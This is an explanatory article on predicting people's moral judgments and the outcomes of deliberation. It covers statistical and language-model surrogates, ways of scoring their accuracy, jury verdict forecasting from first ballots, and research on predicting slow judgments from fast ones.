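# Predicting human moral judgments and the results of deliberation with statistical and language models

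## What is being predicted, and how accuracy is measured

In the study of human opinion, a surrogate model is a model trained or prompted to give the answer a person or group would give, so that researchers don't have to ask them. It may be a statistical model, which is an equation that researchers fit to recorded answers, or a language model, which is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing and can therefore answer questions in words. A persona agent is a language model that has been given a description of a person and instructed to answer as that person. If the description consists of one real individual's own survey answers or interview, researchers usually call the persona agent a digital twin.

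Predicting moral judgments is one of many uses for models that stand in for human respondents. Survey researchers and companies want such models because asking people is slow and expensive. A more ambitious hope is to learn what people would conclude after more thought than anyone has time for.

### Now, after discussion, after long reflection

A surrogate could try to predict three different answers to a moral question, such as whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die. A snapshot judgment is the verdict a person gives after seconds or minutes of thought. A deliberation outcome is a person's verdict, or the spread of opinion in a group, after minutes to days of information and discussion. The endpoint of extended reflection is the verdict, if any, that individuals or whole societies would settle on after moral thinking carried on far longer than anyone has recorded.

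The deliberative poll, originated by the political scientist James Fishkin in 1988, is a standard way to produce a deliberation outcome. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together, typically for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups, question competing experts and politicians, and then answer the original survey again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 of these events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions* describes the first, at which 301 people met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime, with about eleven hours of scheduled sessions.

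One influential reason for wanting to know where extended reflection would end comes from a proposal about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a machine far more capable than its makers should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown further together, to the extent that those extrapolated wishes agree.

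Yudkowsky's opening example distinguishes a decision from a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not get him the diamond. In Yudkowsky's view, moral opinions can be mistaken in the same way, with many more steps between the person and the corrected answer. He calls the length of that path distance. It is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained, medium if he would need extended education and argument, and long if his present self could not understand the answer. Spread is a separate measure of how unpredictable the extrapolated answer is. The actual decision is at the start of the path, which he calls ground zero, and so is a snapshot judgment.

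Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating human volition partly to allow for moral growth. He was disturbed by how recently buses had been racially segregated, and wondered which practices now considered normal would later look as bad. A machine that locked in today's opinions would also lock in their mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example of the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky acknowledged that human volition might prove too chaotic to extrapolate, in which case he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

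A researcher can check a predicted snapshot judgment by asking the person, and a predicted deliberation outcome by running the discussion, which takes more work. For the endpoint of extended reflection, there is no known result to compare a prediction with. All the measures below therefore score predictions of what people answer now or after a bounded discussion.

### Group averages and single people

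Aggregate accuracy is how closely predictions match a group's average answer or the share of people who gave each answer. Individual accuracy is how often the model gives the answer that a particular person gave. A model can match the group figures almost exactly and still predict individual answers poorly.

A common aggregate measure is the correlation between average human answers and the averages a model predicts, calculated across a set of, say, fifty moral questions. The coefficient r is 1 when the fifty points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear relation. It does not depend on where the line runs, so a model that predicts every average 20 points too high still gets r = 1. Mean squared error does reflect such an error. It is the mean of (*p* − *m*)² over all the questions, where *m* is the real average on a question and *p* is the predicted one. Squaring gives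 large errors more weight, so one error of 10 points counts as much as twenty-five errors of 2.

Squared error also converts into a number of human respondents. The average answer of *n* randomly chosen people misses the population average by an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared digital twins with their human originals on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins' averages were off by 0.352 standard deviations, which squares to about 0.12σ², and the researchers equate this with asking ten people. (Eight is closer. And since the square of an average gap can't exceed the average of the squared gaps, even eight may be generous.)

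A model can predict group averages perfectly while predicting individuals poorly. Suppose 60 per cent of a group say yes, and a model assigns yes to 60 per cent of them at random. The chance that it matches a given person's answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. If it does the same for fifty questions with different shares, the correlation between the predicted and actual averages is 1. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by randomly reassigning a set of synthetic answers across people, which leaves the group result unchanged but removes all information about the individuals.

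Averaging also raises correlations by itself, because individual differences cancel out. A formula for averaged brain recordings, from *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026), shows by how much. Suppose a predictor exactly matches the true average answer to every question. If those averages vary across questions with variance 1, and individual answers vary around them with variance 4, the predictor's correlation with the mean answer of *n* people is √(1 / (1 + 4/*n*)). The same predictor therefore has a correlation of 0.45 with one person's answers and 0.98 with the mean answers of a hundred people.

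Wang and colleagues found the same gap in real data. In a framing experiment, which varies how a choice is presented, changing the frame shifted people's answers by 0.761 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.941. By the group effect alone, this was a fair replication. But once the researchers subtracted the average of each experimental condition, the correlation between a person's answer and their own twin's was 0.003. On another of the twelve tasks, the twins had the highest individual correlation of the set, 0.260, but their average effect was in the wrong direction.

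Individual scores can also mislead when they are reported without baselines. Peng and colleagues use a graded version of individual accuracy, which is one minus the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Their twins, built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for uniformly random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person.

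Their correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.197. They computed it across people for each outcome, which tests whether the model can tell one person from another. Other researchers compute it across questions for each person. This tends to give higher figures, because a model that has learned only which acts most people condemn can predict almost anyone's answers fairly well.

### The noise ceiling

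People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, which limits how accurately anything can predict their answers. The highest accuracy that can be expected, called the noise ceiling, is estimated from how consistently people repeat their own answers.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American opinion survey, and asked them again two weeks later. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing matched 35 per cent, and always choosing the sample's most common answer matched 59.3 per cent. The best simulation using prompting alone, which was given each person's interview and other survey answers, matched 72.8 per cent.

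Researchers often divide a model's score by the ceiling, which here gives 92 per cent. But always predicting the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, gives 75 per cent by the same calculation. The simulation closes 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that method and the ceiling, or about two thirds. This is still a real gain, and it is a better measure of how much the personal information improved accuracy.

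The estimated ceiling on accuracy can be too low when it is based on how often a person's repeated answers to the same question agree. Suppose someone would say yes nine times out of ten, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, but a model that always predicts yes is right 90 per cent of the time.

Ceilings for group averages need a different calculation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which dealt with ratings of how authentic images look, randomly split its raters into groups of 12 and 13, 20 times, and measured how reliably the two groups' average ratings agreed. If the averages of two half-groups correlate at *r*, the ceiling for the full group's average is √(2*r* / (1 + *r*)), so an *r* of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 0.91. Maier and colleagues found that the usual estimators, including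 this one, each understate the true ceiling in some settings. Their data came from brain recordings, so the size of the error does not carry over to moral surveys, but there too a model at 95 per cent of an estimated ceiling may have more than 5 per cent left to gain.

Some studies estimate a ceiling from other people instead. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) predicted each participant's choice between two sentences from the majority vote of nine others who had seen the same pair. This is a fair standard for a model with no information about the individual, but a digital twin has that information and ought to be able to beat it.

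### Scoring a forecast of change

A no-change baseline forecasts the outcome of a deliberation without any modeling, by assuming that everyone's opinion afterward will be the same as it was before.

Suppose that before a discussion, 60 of 100 people answer yes to a moral question and 40 answer no. During the discussion, 7 people switch from yes to no and 9 switch from no to yes, so the yes total rises to 62. The no-change baseline predicts that everyone keeps their first answer, so it forecasts 60 and misses the total by 2 points. It is right about the 84 people who didn't switch, 53 who stayed with yes and 31 who stayed with no. A paper could therefore report 84 per cent individual accuracy and a two-point error on the total using a method that includes no information about the discussion.

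Skill on change is how much better a model predicts who changes position, and in which direction, than the no-change baseline does. One simple score is 1 minus the model's individual errors divided by the baseline's errors. The baseline, which makes 16 errors, scores 0 by construction. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than the baseline scores below 0.

One hypothetical competitor predicts the right number of movers, 7 in one direction and 9 in the other, but picks the people at random. Its forecast of the total is exact, but on average it finds fewer than 3 of the 16 movers and wrongly moves 13 people who stayed, so it is right about only 74 individuals. A second hypothetical competitor names ten movers. It predicts that two people will go from yes to no, and both do, and that eight will go from no to yes, of whom six do. It is right about 90 individuals, but its forecast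 total of 66 is further from the actual total than the baseline's.

| Forecast | Predicted yes (actual 62) | Individuals right | Skill on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 84 | 0 |
| Right numbers of movers, picked at random | 62 | about 74 | −0.64 |
| Ten named movers, eight correct | 66 | 90 | 0.38 |

The random picker ranks first when scored on the total but last when scored on individuals. A surrogate that perfectly reproduced all the participants' snapshot judgments would score exactly the same as the table's top row.

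Average opinion in Manchester barely changed. Agreement that death is the right penalty for some crimes went from 3.80 to 3.79 on a five-point scale, and support for ending the presumption of innocence went from 2.66 to 2.64. Yet Luskin and colleagues report that only 58 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times to the death penalty question, and only 45 per cent to the other. Many of the changes were small, and about 8 per cent of participants switched sides on the death penalty.

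*Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, by Han, Fishkin and Luskin, distinguishes gross change, the movement of individuals, from net change, the movement of the total. It found significant net change far more often than not across 22 deliberative polls, so the no-change baseline will not always predict the total as well as it does in the example. In a 2011 South Korean poll, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent, according to Stanford University's figures. The no-change baseline would have missed that result by 35 points.

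Part of any gross change has nothing to do with deliberation. A fifth of the answers that Park and colleagues collected changed over two weeks without an organised discussion. The Manchester participants answered their two questionnaires a few weeks apart, and the event had no randomly assigned control group, so we can't tell how many of the 42 per cent who shifted on the death penalty did so because of something they heard there. No model can identify the people who changed their answers by chance, so skill at predicting change has a noise ceiling too. Estimating that ceiling requires asking a comparable group twice with no discussion in between.

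## Jury verdicts predicted from the first ballot

The oldest statistical forecasts of a deliberation's outcome concern criminal juries. Jurors hear the same evidence, discuss it in private and, in most American courts, must all agree on guilty or not guilty. If they can't, the jury is hung and there is no verdict. A verdict isn't purely a moral judgment, because whether the defendant did it is a question of fact. But juries usually take a ballot before they have settled on a verdict, so researchers can compare that vote with the outcome.

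### Kalven and Zeisel's reconstruction

In 1953 the University of Chicago began a large programme of jury research. Its researchers taped several federal juries in 1955, and the resulting outcry led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. So for *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed former jurors from 225 trials and used their recollections to reconstruct how each jury had divided on its first ballot. In those trials, the side that first had a majority got its verdict more than 90 per cent of the time, according to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries. *Jury Research in America* cites a 1940 study by Weld and Danzig for much the same figure.

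Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation mattered little. In a passage that *A Jury of One* quotes, they compared it to developing a photograph, which "brings out the picture" but doesn't determine what is in it.

Predicting that the first-ballot majority will prevail resembles the no-change baseline for the group, but not for individual jurors. If a jury that must be unanimous starts 8–4 for guilt and convicts, the four jurors in the minority must have changed their votes. A forecaster who expected no juror to change would be wrong about those four and would wrongly predict a hung jury.

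The first ballot was also a better guide to the verdict than the trial judge's opinion. Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges in about 3,500 cases which verdict they favoured, and the judges agreed with their juries 78 per cent of the time. The first-ballot figure comes from a different set of trials, so the comparison is rough.

The 90 per cent figure calls for caution because jurors who know the verdict may misremember the first ballot, and because juries do not always hold that ballot at the start of deliberation. Reid Hastie and colleagues found in 1983 that 28 per cent of the juries they studied voted on entering the room, while 35 per cent waited until they had discussed the evidence at length. In juries that wait, some of the persuasion may happen before the first ballot.

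The figure also depends on whether hung juries are counted. Devine and colleagues pooled first preferences and verdicts from about two dozen studies, mostly of mock juries, in which volunteers read or watch a case and then deliberate as a jury would. Of the 1,215 six-person juries in their table that started with a majority, 897 (74 per cent) returned that majority's verdict. Leaving out the juries that hung raises the share to 91 per cent. Hung juries are much rarer in court. *The Hung Jury* (2003) reports that juries hung in 5.5 per cent of the 3,576 criminal trials in Kalven and Zeisel's survey of judges.

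### Davis's social decision schemes

A forecaster needs a more specific rule than "the majority usually wins" to predict the verdict of a jury that starts 4–2 or 3–3. The psychologist James Davis proposed a general method, social decision scheme theory, in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). The theory uses members' initial preferences to predict the distribution of decisions across many groups.

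The calculation uses a vector, which lists the chance of each possible starting split, and a matrix, or table, with one row for each split. Each row gives the chances that a jury starting from that split will convict, acquit or hang, so the row adds up to 1. If π*ᵢ* is the chance of split *i*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the chance that a jury starting from split *i* reaches verdict *j*, the predicted share of juries reaching verdict *j* is the sum of π*ᵢdᵢⱼ* over all splits.

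If each of six jurors independently favours guilt with probability 0.6, the chance that exactly four favour it on the first ballot is 15 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4² = 0.311, where 15 is the number of ways to choose the four. By the same method, about 54 per cent of juries would start with at least four votes for guilt, 28 per cent would split evenly and 18 per cent would start with at least four votes for acquittal.

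Researchers can invent a matrix to express a hypothesis about how groups decide, or estimate one from juries they have observed. Devine and colleagues say the best supported invented matrix is "two-thirds majority, otherwise acquit", in which a side with at least two thirds of the first votes always wins and any other jury acquits. The table below compares it with the frequencies they compiled for six-person juries.

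| First votes (guilty–not guilty) | Chance of this start | Two-thirds rule | Observed: guilty | Observed: not guilty | Observed: hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 4.7% | Guilty | 98.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 5–1 | 18.7% | Guilty | 82.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4–2 | 31.1% | Guilty | 44.9% | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| 3–3 | 27.6% | Not guilty | 14.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| 2–4 | 13.8% | Not guilty | 3.5% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
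| 1–5 | 3.7% | Not guilty | 0.5% | 92.2% | 7.3% |
| 0–6 | 0.4% | Not guilty | 0.0% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| **All juries** | 100% | 54% guilty, 46% not guilty | 39% | 36% | 26% |

The two-thirds rule therefore predicts convictions in 54 per cent of juries, while the observed frequencies give 39 per cent for the same first votes. Most of the gap comes from juries that first voted 4–2 to convict. The rule predicts that all of them will convict, but fewer than half did.

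Much of the disagreement disappears if we count only juries that reached a verdict. The observed frequencies then give 52 per cent guilty, close to the 54 per cent the rule predicts. But as with the predictions about people, the rule is roughly accurate in aggregate and still wrong about some individual cases. Of the juries that reached a verdict, 30 per cent of those split 4–2 acquitted and 22 per cent of those split 3–3 convicted, and these errors happen to cancel out.

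Davis's method could also estimate the effect of rules that courts were then changing. In the early 1970s the US Supreme Court upheld juries with fewer than twelve members. With the same 0.6 chance of each juror favouring guilt and the same two-thirds rule, increasing the jury from six to twelve members lowers the share of juries that convict from 54 to 44 per cent, because a larger group is less likely to reach two thirds for guilt by chance.

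### The asymmetry towards acquittal

In the observed frequencies, four jurors favouring acquittal got their verdict 79 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for four favouring guilt. MacCoun and Kerr's *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* (1988) established this asymmetry in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies. Across twelve studies, a two-thirds majority for conviction succeeded 67 per cent of the time and a two-thirds majority for acquittal 94 per cent. The success rate for majorities favouring conviction ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across studies, while for those favouring acquittal it never fell below 91 per cent.

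One likely reason is the standard of proof. A juror arguing for acquittal needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, and people who think the defendant did it can accept that the prosecution hasn't proved it. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, a study of four small mock juries, all but three of the jurors who expressed a belief thought the defendant guilty, yet two of the juries acquitted. One juror said that her group had gone against its natural instinct. A forecaster who had asked these jurors whether the defendant did it, rather than how they would vote, would have put the wrong numbers into the matrix.

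Devine and colleagues found that a twelve-person jury would probably convict if ten or more first votes were for guilt, and probably acquit if seven or fewer were. With eight or nine, the verdict was a toss-up. They did not find that two thirds was a real threshold. These estimates rest on few cases, since only 17 of the juries in the table started at 8–4.

Evidence from real courts is more mixed. Kalven and Zeisel found ten juries that split evenly on the first ballot, and half of them convicted. Sandys and Dillehay, who interviewed former jurors in the 1990s, found 24 such juries, of which 71 per cent convicted, compared with 15 per cent in the six-person table. However, *The Hung Jury* reports that 11 of 89 juries with a strong first-ballot majority for conviction acquitted, while 3 of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal convicted. This difference is in the same direction as in the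 mock juries, but with so few reversals it could be due to chance.

*Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* (Kerr and MacCoun, 2012) responds to a handful of field studies that found no asymmetry or the opposite one, and identifies a possible bias in how the field researchers coded their data. The dispute matters for prediction because the matrix's accuracy depends on the juries used to estimate it. Mock jurors typically deliberate for about 30 minutes, and their verdicts have no consequences for a real defendant. A matrix estimated from them may be least reliable for closely divided juries, where a forecast would be most useful.

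### What the first ballot leaves out

A social decision scheme does not include what the jurors say to each other, so it gives the same forecast for a 4–2 jury whether the two dissenters have noticed a flaw in the prosecution's case or are just stubborn. It succeeds largely because first majorities rarely lose.

It would be a mistake to infer that the arguments have no effect. A first majority usually has more people to make its case, so a count of votes is also a rough count of arguments. Garold Stasser and colleagues separated the two in a 1984 experiment that Devine and colleagues describe. They composed juries with a two-thirds majority and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments for each verdict and not the initial split. On this evidence the majority tends to win because it says more, which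 is quite different from Kalven and Zeisel's photograph. (It doesn't follow that the arguments were good ones.)

Other experiments kept the first votes the same and changed the outcome by changing the procedure. Kameda and Sugimori gave a death penalty case to six-person juries split 4–2. Juries that deliberated together from the start usually chose death. When jurors first met in groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group, the reunited juries never chose death and usually deadlocked. Even the order of voting may matter. In Davis's later work, evenly split juries acquitted 75 per cent of the time when the not-guilty side voted first and 61 per cent when the guilty side did. A forecaster would need a separate matrix for each procedure.

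Information from the discussion can improve the forecast. Kerr found in 1981 that the first shift in votes predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did. Tanford and Penrod had mock juries consider three charges in turn. They found that forecasts that used measures of what jurors said were more accurate than forecasts from initial preferences alone, and that the improvement was largest for the first charge.

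The theory also takes the first votes as given and does not predict them. Devine and colleagues report that knowing jurors' personal characteristics improves predictions of their preferred verdicts by only 5 to 15 per cent. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* reports that the factors that matter vary by place. In Washington, DC, African-American jurors in drug cases with minority defendants were less likely than white jurors to vote for conviction on the first ballot, though not on the final one. The study did not find this pattern in the other jurisdictions it covered.

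### Juries simulated by language models

A language model could in principle supply the missing first votes. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs as Jurors* by repeating a mock-jury experiment on a sexual assault case that Fraser and colleagues had run with people in 2023. They collected 2,304 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models rated the defendant's probability of guilt at 64 out of 100, slightly above the human jurors' 59, but they voted guilty only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the human jurors.

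An error of that size becomes proportionally larger when jurors' votes are turned into verdicts. If each of six jurors independently has a 49 per cent chance of favouring guilt, the observed frequencies in the table above imply that 24 per cent of juries would convict. If the chance is 21 per cent, only 3 per cent would. This is only an illustration, since the experiment used 24 versions of the case and jurors' chances would differ between them, but it shows that a model can predict people's ratings closely and still be far off on verdicts.

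In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of trial evidence were on a ten-point scale, then gave three language models the same people's demographic details to predict their ratings. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 2.52 points on average, Google's Gemini 2.5's by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.36. Predicting the human average for everyone would have been more accurate, with an average error of 2.03 points, but it requires asking people first. Training an open model on the human ratings reduced the errors considerably.

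Commercial products seem to have similar problems. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025), quoted in Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case?*, compared several AI mock-juror services on two cases. They found that the services' predictions differed widely from human decisions, from each other and from one run to the next.

In all these comparisons, jurors answer alone. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which tests how simulated jurors respond to a defendant's emotional appeals, also leaves out group discussion. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) simulated deliberation using the murder case from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter persuades the other eleven jurors to acquit. Twelve agents, each playing a character from the film, argued the case and voted after every twelve turns. Ersoz ran the simulation nine times with GPT-4o and nine times with Meta's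 Llama 4 Scout. Seventeen of the 18 juries hung and one acquitted.

Human juries are a better benchmark than the film, which Ersoz used to conclude that the agents were too hard to persuade. Compared with human jurors, the eleven agents who held out for guilt behaved normally. Of the 25 twelve-person juries that started 11–1 for guilt in Devine and colleagues' table, 23 convicted, two hung and none acquitted. Twelve of Ersoz's runs started from the same split, and all twelve hung because the dissenter, unlike most of his human counterparts, never gave in. The set-up may partly explain this, since the dissenter's prompt described him as unshakeable in his commitment to justice, and the program ended the deliberation after three votes without a change.

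## Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Davis's method predicts a group's verdict from its first votes. A related problem is using a person's first answer to predict what they will conclude after more thought. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt at this by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Ought, an organisation that worked on machine learning for deliberation. The paper defines a fast judgment as an answer given within about 30 seconds, and a slow judgment as one that may involve reasoning, research or discussion.

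### Cheap and expensive answers

A model that predicts slow judgments needs examples to learn from, but Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* estimates that one considered answer could take five hours of thought and research. A quick guess takes seconds, and websites collect something similar for free whenever a user clicks on a video or presses Like. The researchers therefore wanted to train models on many fast answers and a few slow ones, so that the models would learn when a fast answer is a good guide to the slow one.

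Fast answers alone can mislead. A video lecture may seem useful for its first 30 seconds but turn out to be full of errors, and a system that recommends videos by counting clicks will still promote it. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, his slides for a 2017 workshop, Evans argued that a system optimised for such easily collected signals might do well at first but would eventually diverge from what people approve of after thinking. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues that feedback people give straight after using a language model may reward surface qualities over how well the advice turns out.

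AI safety also motivated the project. An AI system meant to act as a person would should imitate the person's careful decisions rather than their hasty ones. Ought saw the task as practice for distillation, which means training a fast model to imitate slower human reasoning.

In Evans's slides, slow judgment involves moral deliberation, among other things. Evans explains that the model should predict a person's judgment rather than the truth because the researchers were ultimately interested in judgments that depend on preferences, which have no correct answer. In his made-up example, Alice considers a claim by the politician Mitt Romney that he cut the size of his state's government. She gives it a 50 per cent chance of being true after 20 seconds, 20 per cent after 320 seconds and 0 per cent after about five days of research. The model has to predict the last figure.

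### Fermi questions and political statements

The team nevertheless chose factual questions, because known answers made some extra experiments possible. In the Fermi task, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Some questions combined several facts, such as the population of Moscow multiplied by the angle between a clock's hands at 1.45. Participants could not look anything up.

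In the political task, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The correct answers came from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. In both tasks, participants gave the probability that the statement was true.

Each person answered each question three times in a row. For a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds to give a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it, and a further 180 seconds to reach a slow judgment. For a political statement, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, which allowed up to eight minutes of research in total. Participants could stop sooner. The slow Fermi judgments came after at most about four minutes of unaided thought, so they are still snapshot judgments.

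The dataset contains about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. It covers 2,379 Fermi questions and 1,769 political statements, and the median participant in each task answered only five. Most participants were volunteers who wanted to practise estimating probabilities. The team had used paid workers in a pilot, but struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged them both from looking up the Fermi answers and from entering 50 per cent every time.

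Evans's slides describe a pilot with 37,562 responses and different time limits, which ranged from 5 to 320 seconds for Fermi questions and from 20 to 540 seconds for political statements. Accuracy on Fermi questions rose from 59 per cent for the quickest judgments to 79 per cent for the slowest. On political statements it rose only from 56 to 65 per cent, and squared error tended to increase because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

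In the pilot, only 5 to 13 per cent of answers crossed from one side of 50 per cent to the other between one time period and the next. On Fermi questions, it was more common for people to start at 50 per cent and end at 0 or 100. Given extra time, people mostly moved from "don't know" to a definite answer. People often have a firm view on a moral question from the start, so predicting how they will revise it may be quite a different problem.

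### Masking and the algorithms

Every slow answer in the main dataset came with a fast one from the same person. To imitate a cheaper dataset, the researchers hid many of the slow and medium answers from the models during training. They call this masking. Light masking hid 90 per cent of the slow answers and 60 per cent of the medium ones, while heavy masking hid 97 and 90 per cent respectively.

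They then tested the models on slow answers that were not in the training data. The score is mean squared error (lower is better), calculated on individual answers rather than group averages.

According to a footnote, for every answer in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's medium answer to that question from the training data, and they removed the fast answer 80 per cent of the time. This changed what the test measured, because in most cases the models had to predict without the person's own first answer, using that person's answers to other questions and other people's answers to the same question. In Evans's original formulation, the 20-second guess was an input, though his slides list doing without it as a future direction.

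The team compared several kinds of model:

- Collaborative filtering is the method that film sites use to predict someone's rating of a film from other people's ratings. The K-nearest-neighbours version (KNN) uses the answers of the most similar raters. The singular value decomposition version (SVD) describes each rater and each question with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to make a prediction. Both treated one person's fast, medium and slow answers as coming from three separate raters, which discards the order in time.
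- Neural collaborative filtering uses a neural network to learn the lists of numbers and to predict all three answers as a sequence. A linear version requires the answers to change in a straight line over time.
- Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a linear trend to them. It uses neither the question's wording nor the identity of the person.
- The "clairvoyant" models have the correct answer, which the other models lack. One predicts that everyone will give it with complete confidence. The other, Clairvoyant Mean, predicts the average probability people give when a statement is true, or when it is false.

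### Results

The table gives the mean squared errors that Evans and colleagues report.

| Model | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Political, no masking | Political, light | Political, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
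| Neural | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With no masking, hierarchical regression had the lowest mean squared error of the models without access to the truth. On Fermi questions, its error was 29 per cent lower than that of always answering 50 per cent, but on political statements it was only 10 per cent lower. The square root of the error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss, was 31 percentage points instead of 37 on Fermi questions, and 35 instead of 37 on political statements.

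The best model ignored both the question's text and the person answering. With about five answers from a typical participant, a model that tries to learn individual habits will mostly learn noise, and a couple of thousand questions are too few to learn which kinds of wording people find difficult. Other people's answers to the same question were the most useful information left, but based on the totals, there were only two or three people per Fermi question and one or two per political statement. The smaller number for political statements may partly explain why those predictions were worse.

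With 97 per cent of the slow answers hidden, the best Fermi error was still 0.112, which preserves about two thirds of the improvement over always answering 50 per cent. This is mildly encouraging for using fast answers to predict slow ones. However, the researchers did not report a model trained on the same few slow answers without the fast ones, so we can't tell how much the fast answers contributed.

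The results also lack a no-change baseline, which would predict that each person's slow answer equals their fast one. Always answering 50 per cent is a much weaker baseline, except for people whose fast answer was 50 per cent. So the results don't establish any skill at predicting how answers change. They also lack a noise ceiling, because the researchers did not have people answer the same questions afresh on another occasion.

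The first clairvoyant model always predicts the truth, so its error is also the participants' own squared error as judges of fact. That error was 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on political statements, while answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. By this measure, the volunteers did only slightly better than this baseline, even after several minutes with a search engine.

Clairvoyant Mean, which had access to the correct answers, did better on political statements than any model that didn't. Evans and colleagues took this to mean that a language model good enough to work out the correct answers would improve the predictions. It would, but it could do so while capturing almost nothing about how people deliberate. On a factual question, people who think for longer tend to move towards the truth, so a model can predict their judgments partly from the correct answer. Most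 moral questions have no agreed answers that a model could use in this way.

### The authors' diagnosis

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the problem they set out to study. One fault was that slow answers were too similar to fast ones; they were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. The team recommended tasks that need more research and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little, so that people have a reason to continue.

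Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers ranked participants by their accuracy on a random half of the Fermi data, then checked their accuracy on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two thirds were all equally accurate. Collaborative filtering depends on finding people who resemble each other, so it can do little without stable differences between them. The answers also carried little information, since people tended to give true statements a probability between 60 and 100 per cent.

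The third fault was the small number of questions. The team tried language models on the question text but had difficulty training them without overfitting, which is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does poorly on new ones. A system that can only predict from other people's answers can't make predictions about a question that nobody has answered yet.

One proposed remedy was to ask about something other than facts. The team had already tried asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. That attempt was the closest the project came to predicting "human preferences after deliberation", the aim stated on Ought's data-collection site.

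### Later work

No one appears to have published a repeat of the project with language models or moral questions, although several later studies cover parts of it. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, collected suitable moral data but did not test a predictive model. They had 119 Japanese students judge whether to sacrifice one person to save several, first quickly, then after deliberation, and then after group discussion.

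Evans and colleagues also suggested recording the steps people take as they think. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) does something similar to simulate individual evaluators, but it recorded their explanations after they had made their judgments. Its 21 evaluators took under a minute to judge each item and about five minutes to explain the judgment aloud. *Capturing Opinion Shifts in Deliberative Discourse through Frequency-based Quantum deep learning methods* (2025) uses students' opinions before and after they received new information, but some of the responses are synthetic, so a model trained on them partly learns changes of opinion that no student had.

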